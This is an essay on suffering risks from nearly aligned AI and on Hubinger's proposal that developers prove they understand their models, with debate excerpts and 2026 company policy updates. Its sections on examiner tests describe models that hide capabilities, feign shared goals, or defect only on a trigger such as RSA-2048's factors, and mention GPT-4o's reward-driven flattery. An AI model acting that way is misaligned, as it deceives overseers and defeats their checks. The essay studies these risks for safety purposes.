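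One reply to the commenter's doubt about likelihood is that an AI could cause suffering without any technical mistake, by adopting flawed human values. Leighton and Veldran treat uncontrolled AI with such values as a separate category of suffering risk, alongside human misuse and misaligned AI. For example, an AI that faithfully adopted present attitudes to farm animals might take factory farming to other planets. 80,000 Hours' *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI* argues that atrocities have been so common that people should expect more by default, and that past societies often failed to recognise their own. Recent atrocities also show that extreme suffering can exist alongside great abundance, so wealth alone won't prevent it. This reply answers the doubt better than a defective-brain scenario does, although it places the error in the people whose values the AI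 learned rather than in the AI.

An AI might also be cruel. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* studies how traits such as sadism, spitefulness and punitiveness arise in language models. Its premise is that models learn bundles of related traits from human writing, and that training one trait may also produce others. The Center would prefer a misaligned AI to be indifferent to people rather than malicious. A punitive AI might share most human values and still create suffering on purpose, which places it closer to SignFlip than to MisconfiguredMinds.

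The closest present-day practice to MisconfiguredMinds is optimising a measure of wellbeing. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for optimising language models for their users' long-term wellbeing, suggests asking volunteers how they are doing days or weeks after a conversation. Developers would use the answers first to evaluate models and later, if they prove valid, to train them. The paper also recommends established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, for evaluation. These are sensible choices, but a model trained hard enough on such answers could learn to raise the scores without improving people's lives.

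The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* comes closer still, because it tries to make AI systems themselves happier. Its researchers measure whether a model behaves as though some experiences are good for it and others bad, which is what they call functional wellbeing. They then search for "euphorics", the inputs that models most strongly prefer. Image euphorics look like noise to people, but models describe them as kittens, baby pandas or a woman holding a laughing baby. One text euphoric lists warm sunlight, fresh bread and soft grass under bare feet. In contrived tests, models chose such text over saving a human life.

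The noisy images show that maximising a measure can produce something no person would recognise as a good life. The text is harder to interpret. It describes bodily pleasures that a language model cannot have, which suggests that the measure partly reflects a human idea of happiness the model learned from its training data. The researchers could also reverse the search to find inputs that models strongly disliked, and they advise against doing much of this. The experiment shows how such an error could arise, but not that it has harmed anyone, because no one knows whether these models feel anything.

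### What an examiner would have to know

To catch the error in MisconfiguredMinds, an examiner needs to know what the AI takes happiness to be and whether that idea is correct.

Researchers have made some progress in finding out how a model represents happiness. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) describes a study in which researchers at Anthropic recorded Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity as it read stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They extracted a direction in this activity for each emotion. The main axis along which these directions varied had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. When the researchers raised the Tylenol dose in a prompt about back pain from safe to dangerous, the model's activity shifted along this axis.

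The model used the same directions for its own character, for users and for people in stories. Williams takes this as a reason to doubt that the directions are feelings, since they may be closer to beliefs about how somebody feels. The finding is encouraging for an examiner, who needs to check an AI's beliefs about how others feel. But a correlation of 0.81 accounts for only about two-thirds of the variation in the ratings. It also comes from familiar human emotions, whereas an AI designing new minds would have to judge cases that no story describes.

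The examiner would also have to show that this idea of happiness guides the AI's choices. Williams reports that the Anthropic team strengthened directions for individual emotions but never the pleasantness axis itself. In a separate study, Gilg and colleagues found a direction that tracked which tasks a model preferred. Strengthening it changed the choices of a 27-billion-parameter model, but the same method had no effect on a larger model. Removing the direction left ordinary choices almost unchanged, so it was at most part of what produced them.

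Deciding whether the AI's idea is correct is harder, because people have no agreed answer to compare it with. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, objects to alignment in general because it assumes a stable and identifiable set of human values. Happiness is a clear example. Sotala and Gloor note that Epicurean and Buddhist traditions treat it as the absence of suffering, so an AI that followed them would make tranquil minds and might see no point in making more of them. An AI that equated happiness with pleasure would make very different minds, and as many as possible. The standard measures of happiness also differ. People in the slums of Calcutta report more satisfaction with their lives than outsiders might expect, but satisfaction is separate from how often someone feels bad. An AI that maximised satisfaction could produce minds that approved of their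 lives and felt terrible much of the time.

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) proposes tests for whether a model really has a welfare-like state. For instance, several measures of the state should agree, and it should predict behaviour outside the setting that produced it. Examiners could apply the same tests to a small sample of the minds an AI proposed to create. In the Center for AI Safety's work, however, models' ratings of their own happiness had an average correlation of only 0.47 with their choices between experiences. Even if the measures agreed, that would prove little if they all had the same fault. Williams warns that existing tests cannot reliably distinguish a pleasant state from a preference, a judgement or role-play. A mind that had to act happy might therefore pass all of them.

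An examiner could still check the clear cases. People who disagree about the nature of happiness mostly agree that severe depression rules it out, so an examiner could give the AI descriptions of severely depressed minds that behave cheerfully and check whether its internal activity represents them as happy. If it does, that would be a good reason to stop. But passing this test wouldn't show how the AI judges stranger minds, which the examiner might misjudge in the same way.

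## The dispute over whether better-aimed AI means more suffering

An AI can reverse human values, or fill planets with defective versions of happy people, only if someone has taught it a good deal about what people value. Research that brings AI goals closer to human ones might therefore make near misses more likely before it makes them less likely. In his essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik draws this relationship as a curve and compares it to the Laffer curve in economics. A tax rate of zero raises no revenue, and neither does a rate of 100%, because nobody would bother to earn taxable income, so the rate that raises the most lies somewhere in between.

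Tomasik's curve plots near-miss risk against the amount of alignment research humanity does. With no research, he expects something like a paperclip maximiser, and near-miss risk is close to zero because nobody pointed the AI towards human values. With perfect research, the AI shares human values fully and there is no near miss. Between these extremes, more research raises the risk up to a peak and then lowers it. Tomasik doesn't say which side of the peak humanity is on.

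The curve has this shape because research changes two probabilities in opposite directions. It raises the chance that an AI's goals end up near human values, and lowers the chance that goals in that region still contain a serious error. Near-miss risk is the product of the two. If the chances are 10% and 90%, the risk is 9%. At 50% and 50% it is 25%, and at 90% and 10% it is back to 9%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that the dispute depends on how likely developers already are to get near human values. If they do so almost every time, the first probability can't rise much, and further research should mostly reduce the risk.

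Tomasik gives two cases in which slightly misdirected concern does more harm than indifference. In the first, Anthony, an animal advocate, persuades Briana to care about animals. She concludes that wild animals mostly suffer and campaigns to shrink their habitats, which horrifies Anthony, who would have preferred her to take up stamp collecting. In the second, Buddhist organisations order birds in bulk to release as an act of mercy, and hunters wait nearby to recapture them. Tomasik presumes that concern for animals still prevents more suffering than it causes today, but he doubts that the same would hold for a powerful AI, whose mistakes could be far larger than its successes.

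Tomasik also warns that the vertical axis shows only near-miss risk, not the suffering that a paperclip maximiser or a fully aligned AI might cause. The curve also leaves out the benefits of alignment, which are very large for anyone who values happiness. He thinks people worried about near misses can do more good by studying how to avoid them, for instance through hyperexistential separation, than by speeding up or slowing down alignment research as a whole. DiGiovanni likewise suggests that targeted work may be better, because broad efforts change many things about the future at once and could backfire.

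### The dartboard

The fullest public argument about which side of the peak humanity is on took place on the Effective Altruism Forum. It began when Michael St. Jules (2021), in *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks more than it increases them?*, pointed out that most AI safety work also makes human extinction less likely. An AI that wiped out humanity might cause no astronomical suffering if it had no interest in consciousness, no use for conscious minds in pursuing its goals, and no surviving rivals it could threaten by hurting someone. Preventing extinction would keep open all the ways a surviving civilisation could cause suffering.

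Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who declared a conflict of interest, replied that an AI with random goals was never a likely outcome, because everybody who builds an AI wants it to do what they ask, including people who have never worried about extinction. He thought the first techniques anyone would try would give an AI a goal vaguely related to the intended one, but wouldn't get the goal right. Byrnes restricted this claim to the type of AI he considered most likely. He accepted that with other designs, despite reasonable efforts to prevent it, training might produce an AI that concealed some arbitrary desire, such as wanting its whole field of view to be white.

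St. Jules objected that goals lie on a continuum from random to exactly as intended. He asked why, if moving away from the random end increases the risk of suffering, continuing in the same direction should become safe further along.

Byrnes answered by comparing alignment to a game of darts. The bullseye has a very high score, because almost everyone wants peace and prosperity and almost no one wants astronomical suffering. Some other parts of the board, which represent an AI whose goals vaguely resemble what its programmers wanted, have very negative scores. A dart that misses the board scores zero. Suffering minds are a very specific arrangement of matter, so an AI that optimised for something random would almost certainly not produce any, unless it was itself conscious. If developers were going to miss the board, improving their aim just enough to hit it could be a mistake. Byrnes expected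 them to hit it anyway, so he concluded that better aim would help, which puts humanity to the right of the peak on Tomasik's curve.

The zero for a complete miss is probably too generous, since a paperclip maximiser might find uses for suffering workers or simulations. Correcting it would help Byrnes's case, because missing the board would then be worse. His argument is weaker for darts that hit the board, where it needs the terrible areas to become less likely as aim improves. But as SignFlip illustrates, at least one terrible area is right beside the bullseye in design. If others are too, a player who improves from poor to fairly good will hit them more often, and only a very good player will avoid them.

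St. Jules wasn't convinced that better aim would reduce s-risks, even if developers were certain to hit the board. He mentioned the argument for hyperexistential separation and added two reasons. An AI with more human goals would probably take more interest in sentience, so it or the people it kept alive might create astronomical numbers of sentient beings. Such an AI might also face a greater risk of conflict with others, and Yudkowsky's argument about extortion suggests why.

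Both of these concern how bad an error would be, which the curve of near-miss risk doesn't measure. If better research halved the chance of a serious error from 4% to 2%, but errors caused three times as much suffering because the resulting AI was more capable and more human-like, expected suffering would rise by half. No one in the exchange offered figures for either effect.

The idea that an aligned AI might create as many minds as possible has since become less abstract. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest opinion piece by a critic, claims that a large fraction of AI developers lean towards maximising total wellbeing, and that some of them imagine a cosmos filled with blissful AIs. If this is even partly right, some developers would be aiming at something close to the instruction in Tomasik's MisconfiguredMinds.

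The Center on Long-Term Risk has made conflict one of its two main research subjects. It works on "safe Pareto improvements", changes to how agents bargain that leave every party better off whatever strategies they started with. Such changes could make a conflict less destructive without making the AI care less about suffering. Cook (2025) writes in *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* that the Center has begun drafting policies of this kind to propose to AI companies. The Center has also studied when promoting safe Pareto improvements might undermine them.

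### Ambitious alignment and the problem of cluelessness

Byrnes came to suspect that St. Jules was talking about ambitious value alignment, which tries to bring an AI's goals as close as possible to human goals in all their richness. Byrnes was defending the broader field of research that reduces the risk of catastrophic accidents. This includes testing models before release, working out what would happen if a cosmic ray changed a bit in memory, and asking whether anyone should attempt ambitious alignment at all. Researchers might conclude that it is too likely to backfire and recommend an alternative such as "microscope AI", in which people use interpretability to extract what a model has learned instead of letting it act in the world.

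He conceded that ambitiously aligned AI brings two sources of s-risk that other kinds of AI lack, namely sign errors and threats from other AIs. He added that he wasn't sure anyone was still pursuing ambitious alignment, then said he had overstated this.

St. Jules accepted the distinction but doubted it would hold in practice. Research on how an AI could infer people's values from their behaviour may contribute to ambitious alignment years later, even if safety researchers have by then decided that ambitious alignment is too dangerous. He expected no justified consensus when it mattered most, because people disagree so much about ethics and the likelihood of the worst cases. Interpretability has the same difficulty, since methods for checking a model's values can also help people install them.

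He described his position as "complex cluelessness", a term philosophers use when someone has specific reasons to expect both great good and great harm from an action but no principled way to weigh them. He feared the problem could extend beyond research on value learning to AI safety in general.

Byrnes thought this too pessimistic. He imagined two equally skilled teams about to play a complicated new board game, where only one has spent an hour studying the rules. He would bet on that team, even though it has had no feedback yet and may be fooling itself about its strategy. By the same reasoning, he argued, a world in which somebody has thought about sign errors is better off than one in which nobody has.

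The analogy leaves out what worries St. Jules about the problem. Players of a board game agree on what counts as winning, so preparation can hurt them only by accident, but people who work on AI safety don't all agree on what counts as success. Those focused on extinction would count a surviving but deeply flawed civilisation as a win, and the better they prepared, the more likely that future would become. St. Jules also said that learning about sign errors had been useful to him, but that one of its main effects was to make him less certain about nearly every intervention. He quoted Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who had found that whenever he examined an AI-related project, it seemed nearly as likely to do harm as good.

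By the end, the two men had narrowed their disagreement to how much technical research looks good on some reasonable views but harmful on others. Byrnes thought that most current work looked harmless at worst on any reasonable view, while St. Jules thought that almost all of it involved a real trade-off. St. Jules wanted to treat an intervention as uncertain whenever a reasonable person could disagree about it, but almost all policies of any kind would be uncertain by that standard. He also allowed that long chains of cause and effect are fragile and perhaps deserve less weight, which would favour Byrnes.

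Byrnes made a concession that matters a good deal for rules requiring developers to understand their models. He noted that Muehlhauser's remark was about governance, and said he wouldn't be surprised if governance projects involved such trade-offs much more often than technical research did. These rules belong to governance, although they rely on technical research. Looking inside a model for a reversed sign resembles the harmless work Byrnes was defending, but deciding which models may be released, and giving every developer a reason to build better tools for reading and changing models' values, has wider and less predictable effects.

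Later writers have not settled the matter. *AI alignment researchers may have a comparative advantage* concludes that alignment work arguably makes some types of s-risk likelier and others less likely, depending on what would have happened without it. It still recommends building hyperexistential separation into advanced AI, which it says mostly requires people to understand the inner workings of such systems. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* finds that even for someone who only wants to maximize total happiness minus suffering, the value of alignment work is very uncertain and plausibly close to neutral. It considers alignment much more clearly beneficial for people who care about preserving humanity or improving the lives of those already alive. Cook reports that researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk are developing tools to judge whether the Center's own projects would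 reduce s-risks or make things worse.

### Where language models land by default

Byrnes predicted in 2021 that developers would hit the board by default, and language models now provide some evidence for this. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* observes that models trained to imitate huge amounts of human text seem to absorb human values, traits and patterns of thought. Developers then train the model to behave as a helpful assistant, a character that it largely assembles from characters it learned from that text. If this is right, a language model is on the board before anyone tries to align it. Byrnes also predicted that people would build AIs with a prominent, human-like notion of suffering even without any charitable effort. The emotion directions that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude suggest that this has happened, at least in the sense that models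 represent how pleasant or unpleasant something is for somebody.

However, an AI can represent human values without pursuing them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that language models lack any equivalent of the biological drives from which human values grew. It also reports that recent chatbots resolve tricky moral dilemmas well and seem to reason at the highest of psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. On this account, a model's goals come from its users, and the main danger is that it inadvertently harms other people while carrying out a user's request. Such a model could know a great deal about suffering without having any lasting goal concerning it, and would then have no fixed place on Byrnes's board.

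*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) contends that the behaviours people call misalignment are ordinary features of how humans deal with one another, which models necessarily learn and reproduce. On this view, models fall firmly within the range of human behaviour, and in its worse parts. The Center on Long-Term Risk has a related concern about malicious characters. Cook reports that the Center has helped to show that narrow training can bring out such characters in models, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Its researchers have also investigated whether training a model on games in which one player's gain is always another's loss makes it spiteful elsewhere, but they have not yet published the results.

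The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks it is partly luck that models have mostly behaved decently so far. It mentions an exception, the "MechaHitler" phase of xAI's chatbot Grok, which the company probably didn't intend. It calls its research a bet that the first very powerful systems will resemble today's. The bet could fail if powerful AIs think in concepts that people don't share, or if heavy reinforcement learning produces certain traits whatever character the model began with. Commenters on the post disagreed about both possibilities. One argued that training models to carry out long tasks already pushes them away from pure imitation and towards a central character of their own. Another thought that research on the similarity of concepts across different networks had largely resolved the worry about alien concepts.

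Byrnes doesn't take much comfort from today's models. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, the interviewer had been surprised that Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, could be so capable yet friendly and willing to accept correction. Byrnes discussed a qualitatively different next generation of "brainlike" AI. His post *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* argues that, without a technical breakthrough, the current path leads by default to a ruthlessly sociopathic superintelligence.

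This is compatible with what Byrnes wrote in 2021, since he never claimed that the obvious techniques would get an AI's goals right. But it makes the dartboard analogy less reassuring. A ruthless AI might have a goal derived from something its developers wanted and still give no weight to what happens to minds. In terms of suffering, that is close to missing the board. If such an AI is the default, better alignment has to start from the left of Tomasik's curve and pass over the peak, which Byrnes had ruled out. He could answer that a breakthrough would take developers straight to the far side, but he would need to show that a partial breakthrough was unlikely.

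Forecasts of extinction don't settle whether misaligned AI would be a wide miss or a near miss by default. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls human extinction the default outcome unless governments intervene. An AI could kill everyone to use their atoms for something else, or to replace them with minds it wrongly considered happier. The first AI would be a wide miss and the second a near miss, but the forecast would be correct in both cases.

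For existing chatbots, the evidence favours Byrnes's claim that developers bring AI close to human values without much effort. It is less informative about future systems trained mainly by reinforcement learning, for which the position on the curve would matter most.

### Whether the bullseye is free of suffering

Byrnes gave the bullseye the best score because almost nobody wants astronomical suffering. But people can cause a great deal of suffering without wanting it, as they do when they buy cheap meat. Leighton and Veldran think the underlying problem is values, not technology, because societies don't prioritise preventing suffering. An uncontrolled AI that adopted present values might cause suffering even without a reversed sign or a mistaken theory of happiness. It might expand factory farming, spread wild animals to new places, or make many copies of lives that contain severe, chronic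 pain. It might optimise measures of success that leave suffering out, or create digital minds that suffer as a by-product of other work. It might also fix current attitudes in place, so that later generations could not improve on them.

AI governance documents give some idea of what developers might count as aligned. The Center for Reducing Suffering reports that these documents systematically leave out the interests of animals. They rarely mention animals, and when they do, they usually treat them as a resource for people or part of an ecosystem. An AI that followed such documents faithfully would have little reason to object to farming animals on a larger scale.

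Some writers would therefore change what AI is aligned with. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) opposes aligning AI with humanity's combined preferences, because evolution shaped those preferences for short-term survival and tribal loyalty rather than for the flourishing of large technological societies. The paper treats "pluralistic" alignment, which tries to represent people's varied values, as a thoughtful response to disagreement. But representing varied values doesn't protect against a flaw that nearly everyone shares. Aligning AI with people's aspirations might, but someone would have to decide which aspirations count and could get that slightly wrong.

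Human values also include a wish to see some people suffer. On his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik points to the old and still common religious belief that eternal torment is a just punishment, and to the pleasure people take in their political opponents' misfortunes. He still considers drifting human values less dangerous than drifting AI values, because human brains are much alike and it is hard to imagine most people wanting to create as much suffering as physically possible. An AI without human instincts would have no such barrier. He also finds it plausible that human values will keep improving for at least the next few decades.

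That and the possibility that AI itself will help are the best replies to the pessimists. Even *The case for suffering-focused AI governance* accepts that AI could substantially reduce suffering. For example, cheap meat substitutes might end factory farming even if people's moral views don't change. The record of atrocities that 80,000 Hours cites is a reason to be less hopeful. The case for pessimism is strongest where the victims can't protest and their suffering saves somebody money, as with farm animals now and perhaps digital minds later.

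An understanding requirement would do little about this kind of suffering. An examiner who compared a model's values with those its developer intended would find a match. To notice the problem, the examiner would have to ask what the model would do to animals and digital minds, and treat some answers as failures even if the developer and most of the public were content with them. Leighton and Veldran recommend assessing how AI systems affect suffering, as well as keeping them under responsible human control. Control would let people correct an AI whose values proved flawed, if they wanted to. But Leighton and Veldran list more efficient factory farming among the harms they expect from AI that people control.

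## The 2023 proposal to make understanding a condition of building stronger models

AI developers mostly test a model by watching what it does. For example, when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it published a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. The card described the Alignment Research Center's test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and keep running without human help. Hubinger (2023), in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, welcomed such tests as a way to measure what models can do. But he doubted that they could show whether a model was aligned, and he proposed also requiring developers to demonstrate that they understand their models.

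### Why behaviour may not reveal alignment

If a model hides its ability to write malicious software, testers can fine-tune it on programming tasks, which will push it towards the better answers it has been withholding. To keep hiding the ability, the model would have to interfere with its own training, which Hubinger thinks would take considerable skill. A model that pretends to share its developers' goals gets no such push, because it already gives the answers that training rewards. One commenter added that testers have no reliable measure of alignment to train against, though they have one for capabilities.

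Hubinger thinks that catching a deceptive model might be harder than training one that isn't deceptive, because an examiner has to outwit a capable opponent and a trainer may not have to. He also counts a model as deceptive if it has no hidden goal of its own and only imitates what it predicts a deceptive AI would do. He feared that regulators would wrongly treat a model as safe if it passed an outside auditor's behavioural tests, which would leave companies with little reason to work on preventing deception.

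Near misses can also pass behavioural tests, but many of them would have no reason to deceive their testers. An AI with a reversed copy of human values would have strong reason to, but the AI in Tomasik's MisconfiguredMinds, which has a slightly wrong idea of happiness, would answer honestly. Testers would find the fault only if they happened to ask about a mind that the AI considers happy and people would not. Hubinger doesn't discuss such cases, and a standard designed around his concern could cover deception thoroughly and still overlook them.

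### What the developer would have to show

Hubinger's evaluation would require developers to show that they know "what sort of model they got and why they got it". He wanted to pair this with behavioural tests of capability, so that the required understanding would rise with the model's capability. A rough account may be enough for a weak model, which can't do much harm or sustain a complicated deception. If a model could outwit its testers, the developer needs an account detailed enough to show that it isn't doing so.

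He would keep behavioural tests of alignment too. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, might produce the first clear example of a deceptive model, which researchers could then study closely. He also expected the public to find the demand for understanding reasonable, since other industries don't normally deploy powerful systems that nobody understands. The journalist Ezra Klein and the comedian John Oliver had both recently made this point about AI.

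Hubinger wanted to let companies choose how to meet the standard, because the best techniques may change and because companies are more likely to accept a standard that doesn't dictate the method. They could use mechanistic interpretability, which tries to break a network down into parts with identifiable functions, though he says explicitly that he isn't requiring it. They could also give a convincing account of why a particular training process should produce the intended kind of model and not some other kind.

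The main obstacle was that nobody knew how to prove they understood a model. Hubinger later argued that governments should make evaluations of understanding mandatory once solid ones exist, but that any definition written too early would be easy to game. A critic replied that a test can be necessary whether or not anyone has invented it. Hubinger also hoped these evaluations would catch problems nobody had thought to look for, because a developer who understood a model would know if something was wrong with it.

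This hope is the best reason to expect the standard to catch near misses, but whether it does depends largely on how detailed the developer's account has to be. "This model tries to make people happy and conceals nothing" would be a true description of the AI in MisconfiguredMinds. A developer could support it with excellent evidence and still miss the error, which lies in what the model counts as happiness.

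### The candidate tests

Causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, tests an explanation of how a network produces some behaviour. A researcher might claim that a model chooses between plans by estimating how much pain each would cause, and that only certain parts of the network are involved. The researcher runs the model on a set of inputs, but replaces the activity in all the other parts with activity recorded on other, randomly chosen inputs. If the model still chooses the same plans, the explanation passes the test. If its choices change, the explanation has left out something important.

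Hubinger's main objection was that causal scrubbing shows that an explanation is sufficient, but not that all of it is necessary. A researcher could claim that the entire network matters for every behaviour. There would then be nothing to replace, so the explanation would pass without explaining anything. A commenter replied that Redwood was experimenting with a penalty for larger explanations. It was also testing an adversary that restores supposedly unimportant parts of the network to see whether they change the model's predictions. Hubinger also objected that causal scrubbing accepts only one form of explanation.

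Causal scrubbing could help with near misses because it requires the developer to state what the model computes. If the explanation that passed the test was that the model classifies a mind as happy whenever that mind reports being satisfied with its life, a careful reader might spot the error. But the test only checks whether the explanation fits the model. A vaguer explanation, such as that the model estimates each mind's happiness and ranks the happiest highest, might pass equally well without revealing the error.

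In an auditing game, one team prepares models with known differences or hidden flaws, and another team uses interpretability tools to find them. Hubinger points out that these games measure the tools. A team that finds the planted flaws in 40 of 50 models has shown that its methods work on models like those, but it may not understand the model it is about to release any better than before. Hubinger would still use the games to show that a method is robust.

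How much a game can show about near misses depends on which flaws the first team plants. If every flaw is a secret goal, a high score is mainly evidence about finding secret goals. To learn about near misses, the first team could train a model with ordinary concern for human pain and none for animal pain, then see whether the auditors notice without a hint about where to look.

Examiners could also ask the developer to predict how a model will behave in situations it hasn't met before. Hubinger sees the attraction, because people most want predictions of this kind, such as whether a model will behave well until it is strong enough to turn on them. But he doubts that success on testable predictions would carry over to untestable ones. He refers to RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. A model could behave badly only when it sees the number's factors, which it could easily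 check by multiplying them, but no tester today could supply them.

Developers could also do well on a prediction test without understanding their model. They might become very good at guessing what text usually comes next on the web, or train a second, similar model and watch what it does. The second model would probably share any slight error in the first one's concept of happiness. The developers' predictions would then be accurate, but nobody would learn that the predicted behaviour was harmful.

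Examiners can ask a near-miss model about hypothetical cases and expect sincere answers, which they could not expect from a deceptive model. They could ask it to design a mind and describe an ordinary day in that mind's life. This would work only if they could recognise a bad life from the description, and if the model would make the same choices when it had real power.

In a comment under his post, Hubinger added a test based on training data. After red-teamers find a failure, the developer has to fix it only by removing data. Such a fix is evidence that the developer knows what the model learned from each part of its training, whereas adding examples of good behaviour can fix a specific failure even if nobody knows what caused it. A commenter objected that retraining a model near the frontier costs too much. Hubinger agreed, but said he was looking for anything concrete and expected someone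 could find a cheaper approximation. He wasn't sure whether passing the test would be either necessary or sufficient.

This test can't begin until somebody has noticed a failure, so it can't catch near misses that look like success. Some faults also don't come from the data. OpenAI's 2019 bug was in the training code, so removing labelled examples would not have fixed it. And if a model has learned indifference to farm animals from millions of ordinary documents, a developer might know exactly where the attitude came from and still be unable to remove it without discarding most of the data.

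### Average cases and worst cases

In a comment on his post, Hubinger added that a test of understanding should offer worst-case guarantees. Let *e*(*x*) be 0 if the developer's explanation correctly predicts what the model does with input *x*, and 1 if it doesn't. An average-case guarantee means that the mean of *e*(*x*) over some set of inputs is below a chosen limit. A worst-case guarantee means that *e*(*x*) is 0 for every input the model could receive. An explanation that fails on one input in a million has an average error of 0.000001, which would satisfy almost any average-case standard, but its worst-case error is 1.

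Hubinger argues that an average-case guarantee over a narrow set of inputs is little better than behavioural tests, because catastrophes may come from inputs outside the set. Causal scrubbing has this weakness, since a researcher has to choose the inputs to run it on. Hubinger thinks using all the training data would help a lot but might not solve the problem.

A deceptive model might misbehave only on the rare input that convinces it nobody is watching, and a near-miss model might go wrong only when it designs a mind unlike any in its training data. A worst-case guarantee about everything the model values would cover both cases. But a developer might obtain a narrower worst-case guarantee, such as that the model never misleads its operators, and the AI in MisconfiguredMinds would satisfy it.

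Some near misses don't depend on rare inputs. A model that gives no weight to farm animals may show this in ordinary conversations about food. Even an average-case test would detect this if someone had decided to count it as an error.

Another commenter cited an argument that a scientific theory can have only two of three virtues: generality, precision and realism. If this is true of theories about AI models, near misses are harder to rule out than deception. The claim that a model has no hidden goal has to hold very generally, but it doesn't have to be precise. To rule out a slight error in the model's values, a developer would need an account that was general, precise and, because it concerns an actual network, realistic.

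### Explaining failures after they happen

Hubinger also proposed a weaker standard, which he credits partly to a conversation with the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. Companies would have to explain exactly why each failure happened after it occurred. This is still demanding, and if AI develops slowly enough, it might give companies enough understanding to prevent a catastrophe. He expects that some later failures could be impossible to recover from, so companies would need to reach that understanding before one occurs.

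Small near misses would give companies useful practice. OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering its users in 2025 because its reward was close to, but not exactly, what the company wanted, and a rule of this kind would have required OpenAI to find that cause. But the rule applies only to failures that someone reports, as users did with GPT-4o. The minds in MisconfiguredMinds might have no way to complain, and an AI that helped expand factory farming might look like a commercial success.

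### Gloor's case for looking inside

Lukas Gloor's 2023 argument for understanding AI models directly concerns suffering. Most s-risks lie so far in the future that people have very little basis for predicting what would prevent them. Gloor therefore proposes focusing on the goals of powerful agents. An agent keeps pursuing its goals in a wide range of circumstances, so people who influence how the first very powerful AIs think and what they value could affect the distant future without forecasting it in detail.

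He suggests avoiding AIs that have little to lose. A paperclip maximiser values a flourishing human civilisation no more than an empty universe, so it would lose little if negotiations with rivals failed and might bargain recklessly. He also suggests avoiding malevolent traits like those that evolved in some people, perhaps by studying why they evolved and not recreating the same incentives in training. Finally, he suggests safeguards such as hyperexistential separation, which keeps an AI's design far from the worst outcomes.

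To do these things, people would have to know how advanced AIs work inside and which features of an AI's design reliably make s-risks more or less likely. Gloor accepts that it may be too early for this and wants alignment researchers to watch for when it becomes possible. Even people who expect alignment to fail could use the approach, since some misaligned AIs would be less dangerous than others.

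Gloor is unsure whether alignment research as a whole raises or lowers the total risk of suffering, since it could also turn some wide misses into near misses. He therefore expects its net effect to be smaller than that of work aimed specifically at s-risks, and he recommends combining the two.

A rule like Hubinger's would produce much of the knowledge needed for Gloor's safeguards, but it wouldn't require anyone to build them. Examiners could test thoroughly for deception without checking what Gloor's purpose requires: what a model could lose in a conflict, whether it ever has someone's suffering as a goal, and how small a change to its goals would direct it towards the worst outcomes.

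### Company policies and law at the end of 2026

In 2025, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, made one of the most prominent arguments for understanding models in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He announced that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He was more cautious about the field as a whole, betting that interpretability would become a dependable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Anthropic had found over 30 million concepts in one medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more.

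Amodei called it basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how very powerful AIs work, and thought such AIs could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. But he opposed requiring companies to scan their models at that stage because it wasn't clear what a law should require, a problem Hubinger had also faced two years earlier. Amodei preferred to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability. He wanted scans to find problems such as lying, power-seeking and weaknesses that let users get around safeguards. A method could detect most problems of this kind and still miss a slight error in a model's values.

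Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, once contained something closer to Hubinger's standard. According to the company's history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026), if a model could automate entry-level AI research, Anthropic would have had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from the model pursuing misaligned goals and explaining how the company had dealt with them. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

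Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the old policy with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for safety, with stronger evidence as models become more capable. Once AI can automate research, for example, developers should argue that their models haven't acquired dangerous goals in training, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic doesn't commit to following these recommendations on its own, because it thinks that pausing while less careful companies carried on could make the world less safe.

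Near misses could count as dangerous goals under this wording, but the evidence suggested in version 3.4 concerns deception, manipulation and sabotage. The company includes interpretability in its own plans but not in its recommendations for the industry.

Commentators disagreed about the change. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI argues that it is better for a company to admit its constraints than to leave promises in place that it won't keep, but worries that other companies will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic promises a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one. Hubinger's proposal has the same weakness unless an outsider judges whether the developer understands the model.

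Anthropic has since retired its own target for interpretability. Its *Previous goals* (2026) includes a February commitment that, by 1 October, interpretability would provide "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone" in its alignment assessments. The company had high confidence in meeting the rest of the goal but only moderate confidence in this part, and warned that studying a new model's internals could take longer than the time available before release. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) records that it retired the whole goal on 19 October. It reported that all its recent system cards had included interpretability evidence, but that it had tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than intended. It hasn't yet set a new alignment goal.

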